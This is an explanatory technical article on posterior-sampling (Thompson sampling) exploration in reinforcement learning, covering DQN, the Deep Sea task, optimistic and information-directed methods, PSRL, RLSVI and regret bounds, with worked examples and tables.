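# Posterior-sampling exploration in deep reinforcement learning

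## Background on rewards, uncertainty and Thompson sampling

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its actions determine what data it gathers, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best, to find out whether they are better than they seem. Posterior sampling is one way to decide when to explore. The program keeps a probability distribution over the hypotheses its data have not ruled out, draws one of them at random, and acts for a while as if it were true. The idea goes back to Thompson's 1933 proposal for allocating effort in clinical trials. It is harder to apply in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, because a network trained in the ordinary way gives a single estimate rather than a distribution to draw from.

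### Rewards, values and DQN

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. This is called a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the basic quantities with a corridor small enough to work through by hand. It has three cells in a column, with an exit above the top cell and another below the bottom one. The agent starts in cell 1, at the top, and can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Either exit ends the episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy here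 is to go down in every cell.

To discover that policy from experience, the agent needs to credit early moves with rewards that arrive later. It can do this with the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every further step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and the agent acts optimally after its first move, going down is worth 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. Going up from cell 2 is worth 0.73, since the agent can still turn round, but going up from cell 1 is worth nothing because it ends the episode. At γ = 0 only the last move before the goal has any value, and at γ = 1 both moves from cell 2 have the same value, so the agent can't use the values to choose between them.

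These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over any randomness in the environment. An agent that does not know how its environment works can still use the equation as a training rule. After each move, it shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as currently estimated. This is temporal-difference learning, and the version with the maximum is Q-learning. In Murphy's worked example, the table starts at zero. The first episode happens to end at the goal and raises only the entry for "down from cell 3", to 1. The effect of the reward then moves back one cell per episode, as the second episode raises "down from cell 2" to 0.9 and the third raises "down from cell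 1" to 0.81.

A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames and outputs one Q-value for each available action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). With the same architecture and settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

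Training a network this way tends to go wrong, so DQN uses a replay buffer and a target network to prevent it. The replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and each update trains on a small batch drawn from it at random. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew batches of 32. Without the buffer, successive training examples would be nearly identical and would depend heavily on the current policy. For example, while "left" looks best, the data would come mostly from the left of the screen. The target network is needed because the training target contains the network's own output, so each update also changes the target, and errors can compound until the estimates diverge. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed only at intervals. Murphy describes this as a heuristic remedy.

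### Why the agent must explore

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate. Suppose the agent in the corridor follows this policy and breaks ties by going up. Every entry in its table starts at zero, so it leaves by the upper exit, receives 0, records 0, and does the same in every later episode. Its table is wrong, but it never collects the data that would correct it.

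The tie-breaking rule makes this a contrived case. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a more natural one in a bandit problem, where there is only one state and the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The true rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent initially expects 0.5 from each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate rises well above 0.5. Further trials pull the estimate towards 0.7, which still exceeds the 0.5 it assigns to the untried options. Over ten thousand simulated runs, the greedy agent did not reliably settle on the best option.

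The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. DQN explored in this way: Mnih and colleagues lowered ε in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million. In the three-cell corridor it works well enough, since even purely random moves reach the lower exit in one episode out of four. (Longer corridors are another matter, and may call for deep exploration, planned over many steps.)

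Dithering explores by adding undirected randomness to single actions, and its weakness is that it ignores what the data already show. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one option, 400 in 1,000 of a second, and 2 in 5 of a third. The second option is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third could easily be better. Epsilon-greedy still gives the second and third options equal numbers of random trials, and it wastes more trials as the number of options known to be poor grows. The designer also has to guess a schedule for ε, choosing how quickly exploration should decline before anyone knows how quickly the agent will learn.

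### Ignorance and chance

The third option has epistemic uncertainty, which the second lacks. This uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no amount of data removes.

A coin of unknown bias shows both kinds of uncertainty. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable at first, then after five heads and five tails the distribution over the bias centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation falls to 0.05 after fifty of each and to 0.016 after five hundred of each, by which point the epistemic uncertainty has nearly gone. But if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the standard deviation of a single toss is still 0.5, as it was at the start.

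*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin toss to show that the spread predicted by "distributional" reinforcement learning does not measure how much the agent has yet to learn. Distributional methods train a network to predict the whole distribution of returns (a return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point on), whereas DQN predicts only their average. One well-known version, C51, represents the distribution as a histogram with 51 bins. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whose bias it doesn't know, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. As tosses accumulate, the posterior over the bias concentrates around 0.5, while the distributional estimate settles with half its mass at 0 and half at 1. A network fitted exactly to one head and one tail would give the same estimate as a network fitted to a thousand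 of each, so the estimate does not show how much data the network has seen.

An agent that explored wherever predicted returns were widely spread would keep tossing the coin forever. Murphy describes a similar failure, the "noisy TV problem", in which agents that earn a bonus for surprise drift towards whatever is inherently unpredictable. Distributional learning is still useful for its own purpose, and Osband and colleagues acknowledge that it has improved stability and scores on standard benchmarks, but for exploration the agent needs a distribution over hypotheses.

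### Thompson sampling

Bayes' rule supplies that distribution. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data, and obtains the posterior by weighting each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened:

P(u | data) = P(u) × P(data | u) / Σ P(v) × P(data | v)

The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses v and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten, seeing one head raises the probability that it is biased from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64.

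The beta distribution is the convenient choice for an unknown success rate between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1) and a mean of α / (α + β). As *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out, an untried option starts at Beta(1, 1), which is the uniform distribution, and then each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β.

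Thompson sampling then needs only a few lines of code. The agent draws a success rate for each option from that option's posterior, takes the option with the highest draw, observes the result and updates the counts. The probability that the agent picks an option therefore equals the probability that the option is best, given the data so far.

Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of sampling an outcome where Thompson sampling calls for a success rate. Sampling an outcome adds aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of each trial, to the epistemic uncertainty about the rate. Suppose the agent already knows for certain that one option succeeds 75% of the time and another 50%. If it sampled rates, it would draw 0.75 and 0.5 every time and never choose the worse option. If it sampled outcomes and broke ties evenly, it would choose the worse option on 37.5% of steps, indefinitely.

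Suppose option A has 8 successes and 2 failures, so its posterior is Beta(9, 3) with mean 0.75, and option B is untried. A greedy agent chooses A. Thompson sampling chooses B whenever B's draw exceeds A's draw, a. Since B's draw is uniform, this happens with probability 1 − a, which averages 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 over A's posterior. If B is tried and fails, its posterior becomes Beta(1, 2), and the chance that its draw exceeds a falls to (1 − a)². Since 1 − a follows Beta(3, 9), this chance averages (3 × 4) / (12 × 13) ≈ 0.077. After a second failure, the chance for a given a is (1 − a)³. The last column gives the probability of choosing B under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, where B receives half of the random choices.

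| Record of B | Posterior of B | Chance that B's draw exceeds a | Thompson sampling picks B | Epsilon-greedy picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | Beta(1, 1) | 1 − a | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | (1 − a)² | 12/156 = 0.077 | 0.05 |
| Two failures | Beta(1, 3) | (1 − a)³ | 60/2184 = 0.027 | 0.05 |

At these rates, the agent would wait an average of 4 steps for its first trial of B, another 13 for the second and another 36 for the third. This calculation holds A's record fixed, although in practice the agent would also be trying A and updating its posterior. Exploration declines without a schedule because the posterior probability that B is better falls. Exploration can also increase. If B had succeeded on its first trial, the probability of choosing it next would have risen from 0.25 to 0.42. Epsilon-greedy tries B a fifth as often as Thompson sampling when B is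 unknown, and nearly twice as often once B has failed twice. In the example with 600, 400 and 2 successes, Russo and colleagues report that Thompson sampling chooses the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so almost all exploratory trials go to the third option, which could still be the best.

The standard measure of exploration is regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. If A's true rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, each choice of B adds 0.25 to the regret. Epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 loses 12.5 successes per thousand steps on average for as long as it runs, even after it has identified A as the better option. In the simulations with rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average regret per step shrank towards zero under Thompson sampling but not under the greedy agent. The gap is wider in larger problems. Russo and colleagues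 also simulated a commuter choosing among 184,756 routes through a road network. Thompson sampling soon came close to the best route, while epsilon-greedy, which tried whole routes at random, learned far more slowly.

Thompson sampling skips the planning that a fully Bayesian agent would do. Such an agent would work out in advance how each possible result would change its posterior and what that change would be worth in later choices. For n options and h remaining steps, Murphy puts the number of posteriors to consider on the order of h^(2n), which is 10^40 for ten options and a hundred steps. Exact solutions that need less computation exist for some simple bandits but do not carry over to the general case. Thompson sampling tries an uncertain option only because the values it draws for that option are sometimes high. Even so, theorists have shown that its regret in bandit problems grows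 at the optimal rate.

Those guarantees depend on a sound posterior. Russo and colleagues compared two Thompson sampling agents on a problem where delays on different roads rise and fall together, as they do in bad weather. The agent that wrongly treated each road's delays as independent did substantially worse than the one that modelled the correlation. In a bandit with a beta prior, the agent can compute the correct posterior by counting successes and failures. No such counting rule exists for the weights of a deep network, and in a task with many steps the agent must also sample either a hypothesis about the whole environment or a Q-function.

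## Deciding whether a task needs exploration planned over many steps

Epsilon-greedy is good enough for the three-cell corridor. Other tasks give no reward until the agent has made a long run of correct moves, which random moves almost never produce. These tasks call for deep exploration, a term that Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* for exploration that weighs both what an action reveals immediately and how it positions the agent to learn later. An agent that explores deeply will accept a series of small losses to reach a state where it can learn something.

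### The Deep Sea task

The standard illustration is Deep Sea, an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and at each step moves down and either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that moves right at every step also receives a reward of 1 at the bottom right corner, which makes the best return 0.99. If the agent moves left even once, it can't reach that corner until the next episode. Which action means "right" varies from cell to cell in a fixed random pattern, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat one action.

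An agent that acts at random succeeds once in 2^N episodes, which is about one in a million at N = 20 and one in 10^15 at N = 50. Epsilon-greedy can do even worse, because the agent learns from the small penalties to prefer left. If its estimates favoured left in every cell, an agent with ε = 0.1 would move right on one step in twenty, and at N = 20 it would succeed about once in 10^26 episodes.

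In the version that Osband and colleagues analyse, the corner holds either treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The agent knows everything about the grid except what the corner holds and which action is which in each cell. A greedy agent values the corner at zero, the average of the two outcomes, so it never accepts the penalty for going there. A "myopic" agent, which also values what it will learn from the next observation, stops moving right as soon as it has learned which action is which in the first cell.

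| Way of exploring | Episodes needed to learn the best policy | At N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or myopic | Unlikely ever to learn it | – |
| Dithering | On the order of 2^N | About a million |
| Optimism (assume treasure) | At most about N | 20 |
| Posterior sampling | At most about 2N on average | 40 |

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) included Deep Sea in bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks that each isolate one ability. According to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), 62 of the 468 tasks in bsuite test exploration. The Deep Sea experiment uses the version with a deterministic reward, runs each agent for 10,000 episodes at even sizes from N = 10 to N = 50, and checks whether it learns in fewer than the 2^N episodes expected of dithering. Success on the smallest grids proves little, because random actions should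 succeed about ten times in 10,000 episodes at N = 10, but less than once at N = 14.

Osband and colleagues compared DQN, the actor-critic agent A2C, and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble of value networks and acts on one of them at a time. Only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on the large grids. A full bsuite evaluation of DQN cost under $6 in 2019, so developers have little reason to skip the test.

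### Keeping one hypothesis for a whole episode

Posterior sampling explores deeply only if the agent keeps its sampled hypothesis for the whole episode. Suppose the agent has learned the controls and must move right ten times to reach a corner whose contents it doesn't know. Half of its posterior favors going right at every step, and the other half favors going left. If the agent samples once per episode, it makes all ten moves to the right in half of its episodes. If it resamples at every step, each draw has a one-half chance of favoring right, because the agent observes nothing along the way that reveals what the corner holds. With the same posterior, it then makes all ten moves in only one of 2^10 = 1,024 episodes on average, which is no better than acting at random.

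In a bandit problem, resampling at every step is the same as resampling once per episode, because each episode has only one step. This makes it easy to resample at every step in longer tasks too, which is a mistake. Osband and colleagues note that a 1998 method by Dearden and others sampled value functions but resampled them at every step, and so did not explore deeply. Keeping one sample for a whole episode also has a drawback, since the agent does not act on what it learns until the next episode begins.

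### Other ways to direct exploration

The fully Bayesian, or Bayes-optimal, agent credits each action with the exact value of the information it brings. It treats its belief b, the posterior over environments, as part of the state:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here r is the expected reward under the current belief, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and b′ is the belief after seeing s′. As in bandits, any realistic task has far too many possible beliefs for this calculation to be feasible.

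Holding the belief fixed and planning with the average model simplifies the problem, but the plan then includes no value for learning. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) measured the resulting loss on Loop, a small task in which one of two circuits gives twice as much reward as the other. Over 1,000 steps, the agent that planned with the average model earned a reward of 233, compared with 377 for posterior sampling. The remaining methods all replace the exact value of information with an incentive to explore that is easier to compute.

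An optimistic agent acts on an upper estimate of the reward it could get. In a bandit, it can score each option by its average reward plus c/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that option and c sets how optimistic it is. In a longer task, it considers every environment model that is still plausible and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. If the reward is lower than estimated, the new data lower the estimate. Optimism beats posterior sampling in the Deep Sea table because it assumes there is treasure in every episode, while posterior sampling draws a hypothesis with treasure only half the time.

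The difficulty is deciding which models are plausible. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) point out that practical optimistic algorithms set a separate range for each state and action, then take the top of every range at once. Suppose a policy's value is the average of 100 independent quantities, each uncertain by ±0.2. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average is uncertain by only ±0.02, but the optimistic agent overestimates it by 0.2. The excess grows with the square root of the number of states.

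A tighter joint range would remove the excess, but finding the best policy over such a range can be computationally intractable, even in bandit problems. Posterior sampling avoids both the excess and the intractable search because it samples all the quantities jointly, so their errors cancel within the sample, and it solves only one model. Osband and Van Roy also prove that posterior sampling's expected regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm of the usual design, if the agent's prior matches the environments it will meet.

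Many deep agents explore optimistically by adding a visit bonus to the reward, typically 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. The bonus feeds into the Q-function, so the agent can seek out a rarely visited state many steps away. The method needs no posterior and works with most learning algorithms. In video games, where screens rarely repeat exactly, designers replace the count with a "pseudo-count" from a model of how familiar each screen is.

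Visit counts can be a poor measure of uncertainty about value, as Osband and colleagues show in their paper on randomised prior functions with a bandit whose rewards are linear in the features of each option. For example, suppose an agent has tried options (1, 0) and (0, 1) a thousand times each and found average rewards of 0.3 and 0.4. It has never tried (0.5, 0.5), so that option gets the largest count-based bonus. But linearity implies that its average reward is about 0.35, which is worse than the second option's, and trying it would teach the agent almost nothing. The opposite error can occur when two screens look nearly identical except for a key that determines the reward, because a familiarity model may rate the second screen as well known. A posterior over values avoids both errors if it generalises in the right way.

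Random network distillation measures novelty with two neural networks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) fixes one network at its random initial weights and trains the other to reproduce the first network's output on observations the agent has met. The remaining error is the exploration bonus, which tends to be large on unfamiliar observations and to shrink with experience. The bonus avoids the noisy-TV problem because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation.

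In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. After about two billion frames, the best agent trained with the random network distillation bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the game's own reward switched off, agents trained with the bonus still found more than half the rooms. These results show that an agent can explore a task with very sparse rewards without a posterior over values. However, Burda and colleagues relate the bonus to the uncertainty of an ensemble trained to predict zero everywhere, so it carries no information about which discoveries matter for reward. The bonus also changes the objective, and the builder has to balance it against the task's own reward.

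**Information-directed sampling.** Posterior sampling never tries an action that it knows cannot be the best, however much that action would reveal. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example in which one of K options pays 1 and the others pay 0. An extra option never pays more than 0.5, but the exact amount identifies the winner. Posterior sampling and optimism both ignore the extra option and test the others one by one. With K = 100, posterior sampling tries about 50 losing options on average. Information-directed sampling picks the extra option first and loses less than 1 in total. Its rule is to minimise

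(expected regret)² / (information gained about which action is best)

Calculating the exact information gain often takes a lot of computation. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) approximates it with log(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the Q-values across an ensemble and ρ² is the variance of the returns. The agent therefore gives less weight to observations that are mostly noise, whereas posterior sampling ignores how noisy an observation will be. On 55 Atari games, a version with constant ρ² reached a median of 187% of the human score, compared with 139% for Bootstrapped DQN with the same architecture. A version that estimated ρ² reached 253%, but it also had to train a network to predict the distribution of returns. The first comparison is only suggestive, because Nikolov and colleagues also changed the optimiser,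 and most Atari games do not require deep exploration.

**EUBRL.** Ma and Lee use epistemic uncertainty to guide the agent without sampling at all. Their agent plans with the average model but replaces the reward by

(1 − p) × estimated reward + p × u

where u is the epistemic uncertainty about the state and action, and p is u divided by its maximum. An ordinary bonus would leave the estimated reward at full weight even when the agent has almost no data behind it. In EUBRL that estimate counts for little at first and takes over as u shrinks.

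EUBRL earned 395 on Loop, compared with 377 for posterior sampling. On Chain, a noisy five-state task, EUBRL earned 3,473 and posterior sampling earned 3,158, though two older bonus methods came within 11 points of EUBRL. More surprisingly, posterior sampling scaled poorly on Deep Sea as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suggest that it sampled too often and kept exploring when it had nearly converged. The prior may also be a reason, since the estimate of 2N episodes assumes the agent already knows the grid's layout.

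So far EUBRL depends on tables of states and an exact posterior, and Ma and Lee leave neural networks to future work. EUBRL can also fail permanently when the prior is wrong and has too little uncertainty. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the initial uncertainty is so low that the agent is very likely to keep choosing the worse arm.

### A test for the builder

A builder can start by running a random policy and counting how often it earns any reward. If it succeeds with probability p per episode, the first success takes about 1/p episodes. In a simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second, random play in Deep Sea would take about 17 minutes to find the reward at N = 20, 12 days at N = 30 and 36,000 years at N = 50. Faster simulation therefore helps dithering only to a limited extent, since a thousandfold speedup lets random play find sequences only about ten moves longer in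 the same time.

The next check is whether the actions with the highest values under random play are the right ones. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examined 155 deterministic environments and found that in many of them an agent can act optimally by taking whichever action would have the highest value if all later moves were random. This holds in about four-fifths of the environments that PPO, a popular deep learning algorithm, solves efficiently. The paper defines the effective horizon as roughly how many steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide to the rest. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this explanation to environments with random outcomes.

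Deep Sea fails this check. At N = 20, a first move to the right raises a random player's chance of the reward from zero to about 0.000002 but incurs a penalty of 0.0005, so an agent that acted on the random player's values would go left. For a new task, the builder can estimate these values from random episodes, act greedily on them and see whether the return improves. If it does, dithering is a sensible first choice.

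Dithering is most likely to be enough when rewards are dense, many action sequences earn something, and the agent can recover from mistakes. It is very unlikely to work when the only reward lies behind a long sequence of specific choices, especially if one error ends the attempt or the correct path looks slightly worse at every step. Adding intermediate rewards can make these harder tasks suitable for dithering, but Burda and colleagues observe that designing such rewards for every task is often impractical.

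Even when dithering would eventually work, long episodes can be a reason to plan exploration over many steps. At N = 10, a robot that needs one minute per episode would take about 17 hours to succeed once by moving randomly. Posterior sampling would take about 20 minutes if the robot's prior were as good as the agent's in the Deep Sea analysis.

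## Choosing between sampled environment models and sampled value functions

When a task calls for deep exploration, the designer must choose what the agent samples from its posterior. The agent can sample a model of the environment, meaning a full set of transition probabilities and rewards, and then compute the best policy for that model. Or it can sample a Q-function and act greedily on it, with no model to solve. The theory is more complete for sampled models, but sampled value functions are easier to add to an agent like DQN.

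### Sampling a model: PSRL

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) repeats a short loop. With a finite list of states and actions, it runs as follows:

1. For every state and action, keep a posterior over the next state and over the reward. A Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, makes the transition part a matter of counting how often each next state has followed.
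2. At the start of an episode, draw one set of transition probabilities and one mean reward for every state and action. Together they form a complete model.
3. Solve that model by applying the Bellman equation backwards from the last step.
4. Follow the resulting policy until the episode ends.
5. Add the observed transitions and rewards to the posterior.

Malcolm Strens proposed this loop in 2000 as a heuristic, under the name "Bayesian dynamic programming". *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) renamed it and proved the first regret bound for it. Until then, almost all reinforcement learning algorithms with comparable guarantees had relied on optimism.

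A single decision shows how the loop differs from greedy planning. In some state, a known action pays 4, and a risky action pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent started with a uniform prior over the success rate and has seen one success in four tries, so its posterior is Beta(2, 4) with a mean of 1/3. The risky action's expected payoff is therefore 3.3, so a greedy agent never retries it. PSRL draws a success rate p from the posterior and retries the risky action whenever 10p exceeds 4. The chance that p exceeds 0.4 is 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, so this happens in about 34% of episodes.

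So far this is a bandit problem. Planning matters once the state is some way from the start and a different route is worth 4.5 for certain. The state is worth 4 under the average model, so a greedy agent never goes there. Under a sampled model, it is worth the larger of 4 and 10p, so PSRL goes there whenever p exceeds 0.45, in about 26% of episodes. It then takes the risky action on arrival because it is still using the same sample.

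The 2013 proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret of an episode equals the average amount by which the sampled model overstates the chosen policy's return. In the one-state example, when the agent picks the risky action, the sampled model predicts an average reward of 5.4, but the agent earns 3.3. Over all episodes, the overstatement averages 0.69. This equals the regret, since an agent that knew p would earn 4.47 on average and PSRL earns 3.78. Following an overrated policy also tends to correct the overstatement, because the agent collects data on that policy.

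### Sampling a value function: RLSVI

Solving a sampled model is easy when the environment has a few hundred states but infeasible when the states are video game screens. Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Osband and colleagues develop in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, instead samples a Q-function by fitting it to data with deliberately added noise.

Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) modifies ordinary least-squares value iteration, which computes a Q-function for one remaining step, then for two, and so on up to a planning horizon of H steps. Each stage fits the parameters by least squares to the targets r + max Q(s′, a′), where Q comes from the previous stage. RLSVI adds random noise z, with mean 0 and variance v, to each stored reward. It also pulls the parameters towards a random draw from their prior, rather than towards the prior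 mean as the ordinary method does. The agent acts greedily on the resulting Q-functions for a whole episode, then draws new noise and fits again.

Estimating one unknown number θ is enough to show why noisy data can yield a posterior sample. Let the prior on θ be normal with variance λ, and let each of n observations y equal θ plus normal noise of variance v. The noisy fit is

θ̃ = [ Σ(y + z)/v + m/λ ] / ( n/v + 1/λ )

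where m is a random draw from the prior. Averaged over z and m, this equals the posterior mean, and its variance is 1/(n/v + 1/λ), which is exactly the posterior variance. The same holds for linear regression with any number of features. When data are scarce the noise moves the estimate a long way, and when data are plentiful it averages out.

In the earlier example, the risky action paid 10, 0, 0 and 0. A uniform prior on the success rate gives the action's value a prior mean of 5 and a variance of 8.3, and gives the payoffs an average noise variance of 16.7. With these settings, the noisy fit has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.67. It exceeds 4 in about 34% of episodes, the same as PSRL to the nearest percentage point. However, the builder has to choose the noise variance v. With v = 1, the mean would be 2.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, and the agent would retry the risky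 action about once in 500 episodes. Osband and colleagues describe another version that doesn't need v because it fits the Q-function to transitions resampled with replacement from the stored data.

The noise produces deep exploration by spreading backwards through the stages. Suppose the agent has tried one distant action once and everything else thousands of times. With one step remaining, only that action's value varies between draws. With two steps remaining, the values of actions that lead to it also vary, and so on back to the start. In some episodes, the drawn values are high enough that the agent heads for the distant action from the start. This requires each transition to keep the same noise through all H stages. If the noise were redrawn at every stage, positive and negative errors about the same transition would partly cancel before they reached the start.

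RLSVI only approximates a posterior over Q-functions, because its targets are estimates and the maximum over actions distorts their distribution. But it needs no environment model, and the computation it requires depends on the number of parameters and stored transitions, not the number of states. Its deep version trains an ensemble of networks, each on differently perturbed data.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

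In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes, and T = HK the total number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Õ marks an upper bound that omits constant and logarithmic factors, and Ω marks a lower bound that omits constant factors.

A Bayesian bound limits the average regret over environments drawn from a prior, which for PSRL is the agent's own. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in the class, so it implies the same bound on average. The newest result for PSRL is Bayesian. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that the unmodified algorithm's regret grows at the best possible rate under any prior, including priors that link what happens in different states. For sampled Q-values, *Q-Learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal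 and Azati, 2026) proves a worst-case bound for the PSQL algorithm.

| Algorithm | Proved or reported by | Regret | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Õ(HS√(AT)) | Bayesian, any prior |
| PSRL | Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Õ(H√(SAT)) | Bayesian, independent Dirichlet priors |
| PSRL | Goo and Hong, 2026 | Õ(H√(SAT)) | Bayesian, any prior |
| RLSVI | Osband and colleagues, 2017 | Õ(H√(SAT)) | Bayesian, one uninformative prior |
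| RLSVI | Russo, 2019 | Õ(H³S^1.5 √(AT)) | Worst-case |
| PSQL | Agrawal and colleagues, 2026 | Õ(H²√(SAT)) | Worst-case |
| Any algorithm | Lower bound | Ω(H√(SAT)) | Worst-case |

Every upper bound grows with √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The lower bound applies when the transition rules may differ from one step of an episode to the next, as in Goo and Hong's analysis. If the rules stay the same throughout the episode, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H. The 2017 bound for PSRL exceeds this smaller bound by a factor of √H, and the 2013 bound exceeds it by a factor of √(SH).

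Closing the gap took so long partly because the sampled transition probabilities and the value function computed from them come from the same draw. Standard error bounds assume a fixed value function, and a bound that covers every possible value function is larger by a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true model with the observed frequencies, so the extra factor applies only to the difference between the two models' value functions. This difference is small when regret and model errors are small.

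*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that PSRL can learn slowly in particular environments even when its Bayesian bound is good. If the prior gives an environment a probability of 0.01, the expected regret there can be at most 100 times the average. A continuous prior gives each single environment a probability of zero, so this argument gives no bound. Theorists have obtained tight worst-case bounds by adding optimism to posterior sampling, in algorithms such as OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI.

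None of these bounds predicts how long an agent will take to learn. Osband and Van Roy's bound, 10H√(SAT log(4SAT)), is explicit enough to check. For a problem the size of Deep Sea at N = 20, with 400 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode, it exceeds the total reward available until about 46 million episodes have passed, whereas random play reaches Deep Sea's rewarding corner in about one million episodes.

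The bounds are more useful for showing how learning time scales. Osband and Van Roy tested chains of up to 100 states where an agent earns a reward only by moving right at every step. The predicted learning time was proportional to N³ for PSRL and to N⁵ for UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, and the measured times matched these predictions almost exactly. The N³ prediction rests on a bound that they conjectured but did not prove. Doubling the chain multiplied the number of episodes by about 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2. They also ran a variant that adds independent normal noise to each Q-value, much as RLSVI does with a table. Its learning time grew as N⁴, so sampling whole models scaled better even where both methods were feasible.

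### Q-learning with posterior sampling

PSQL is closer to ordinary Q-learning than RLSVI is because it updates after each step and never refits old data. For each state, action and step number, it keeps a normal distribution whose mean is the current Q-value and whose variance is proportional to 1/n after n visits. The agent draws a value for each action, takes the action with the highest draw, and moves that action's mean a fraction (H + 1)/(H + n) of the way towards the new target.

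Its upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H, the number of steps in an episode. An optimistic form of Q-learning had already closed that gap in 2021, so the theorem does not show that sampling is better than optimism.

PSQL also draws new values at every step, which normally prevents deep exploration. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the training target from the highest of several draws at the next state. The targets are then optimistic with high probability, and the stored means propagate that optimism back to the starting state.

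A simpler version uses ordinary single draws in its targets. It has no proof, but it did better in the experiments, with lower regret than RLSVI and an optimistic Q-learner on chains of 7 to 14 states and on 4 × 4 grids. The experiments only weakly support the theorem, because the tuned agents used a posterior variance that was, relative to the largest possible value, more than 100,000 times smaller than the one in the proof.

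### Which assumptions fail with neural networks

All the bounds in the table assume that the agent can list its states and visit them repeatedly. An Atari agent rarely sees the same screen twice, so a bound that grows with S is useless. Goo and Hong also prove a bound of Õ(d√(H³K)) for environments described by d parameters per step, but the agent must know the relevant features in advance. A deep network instead learns its features, which keep changing during training.

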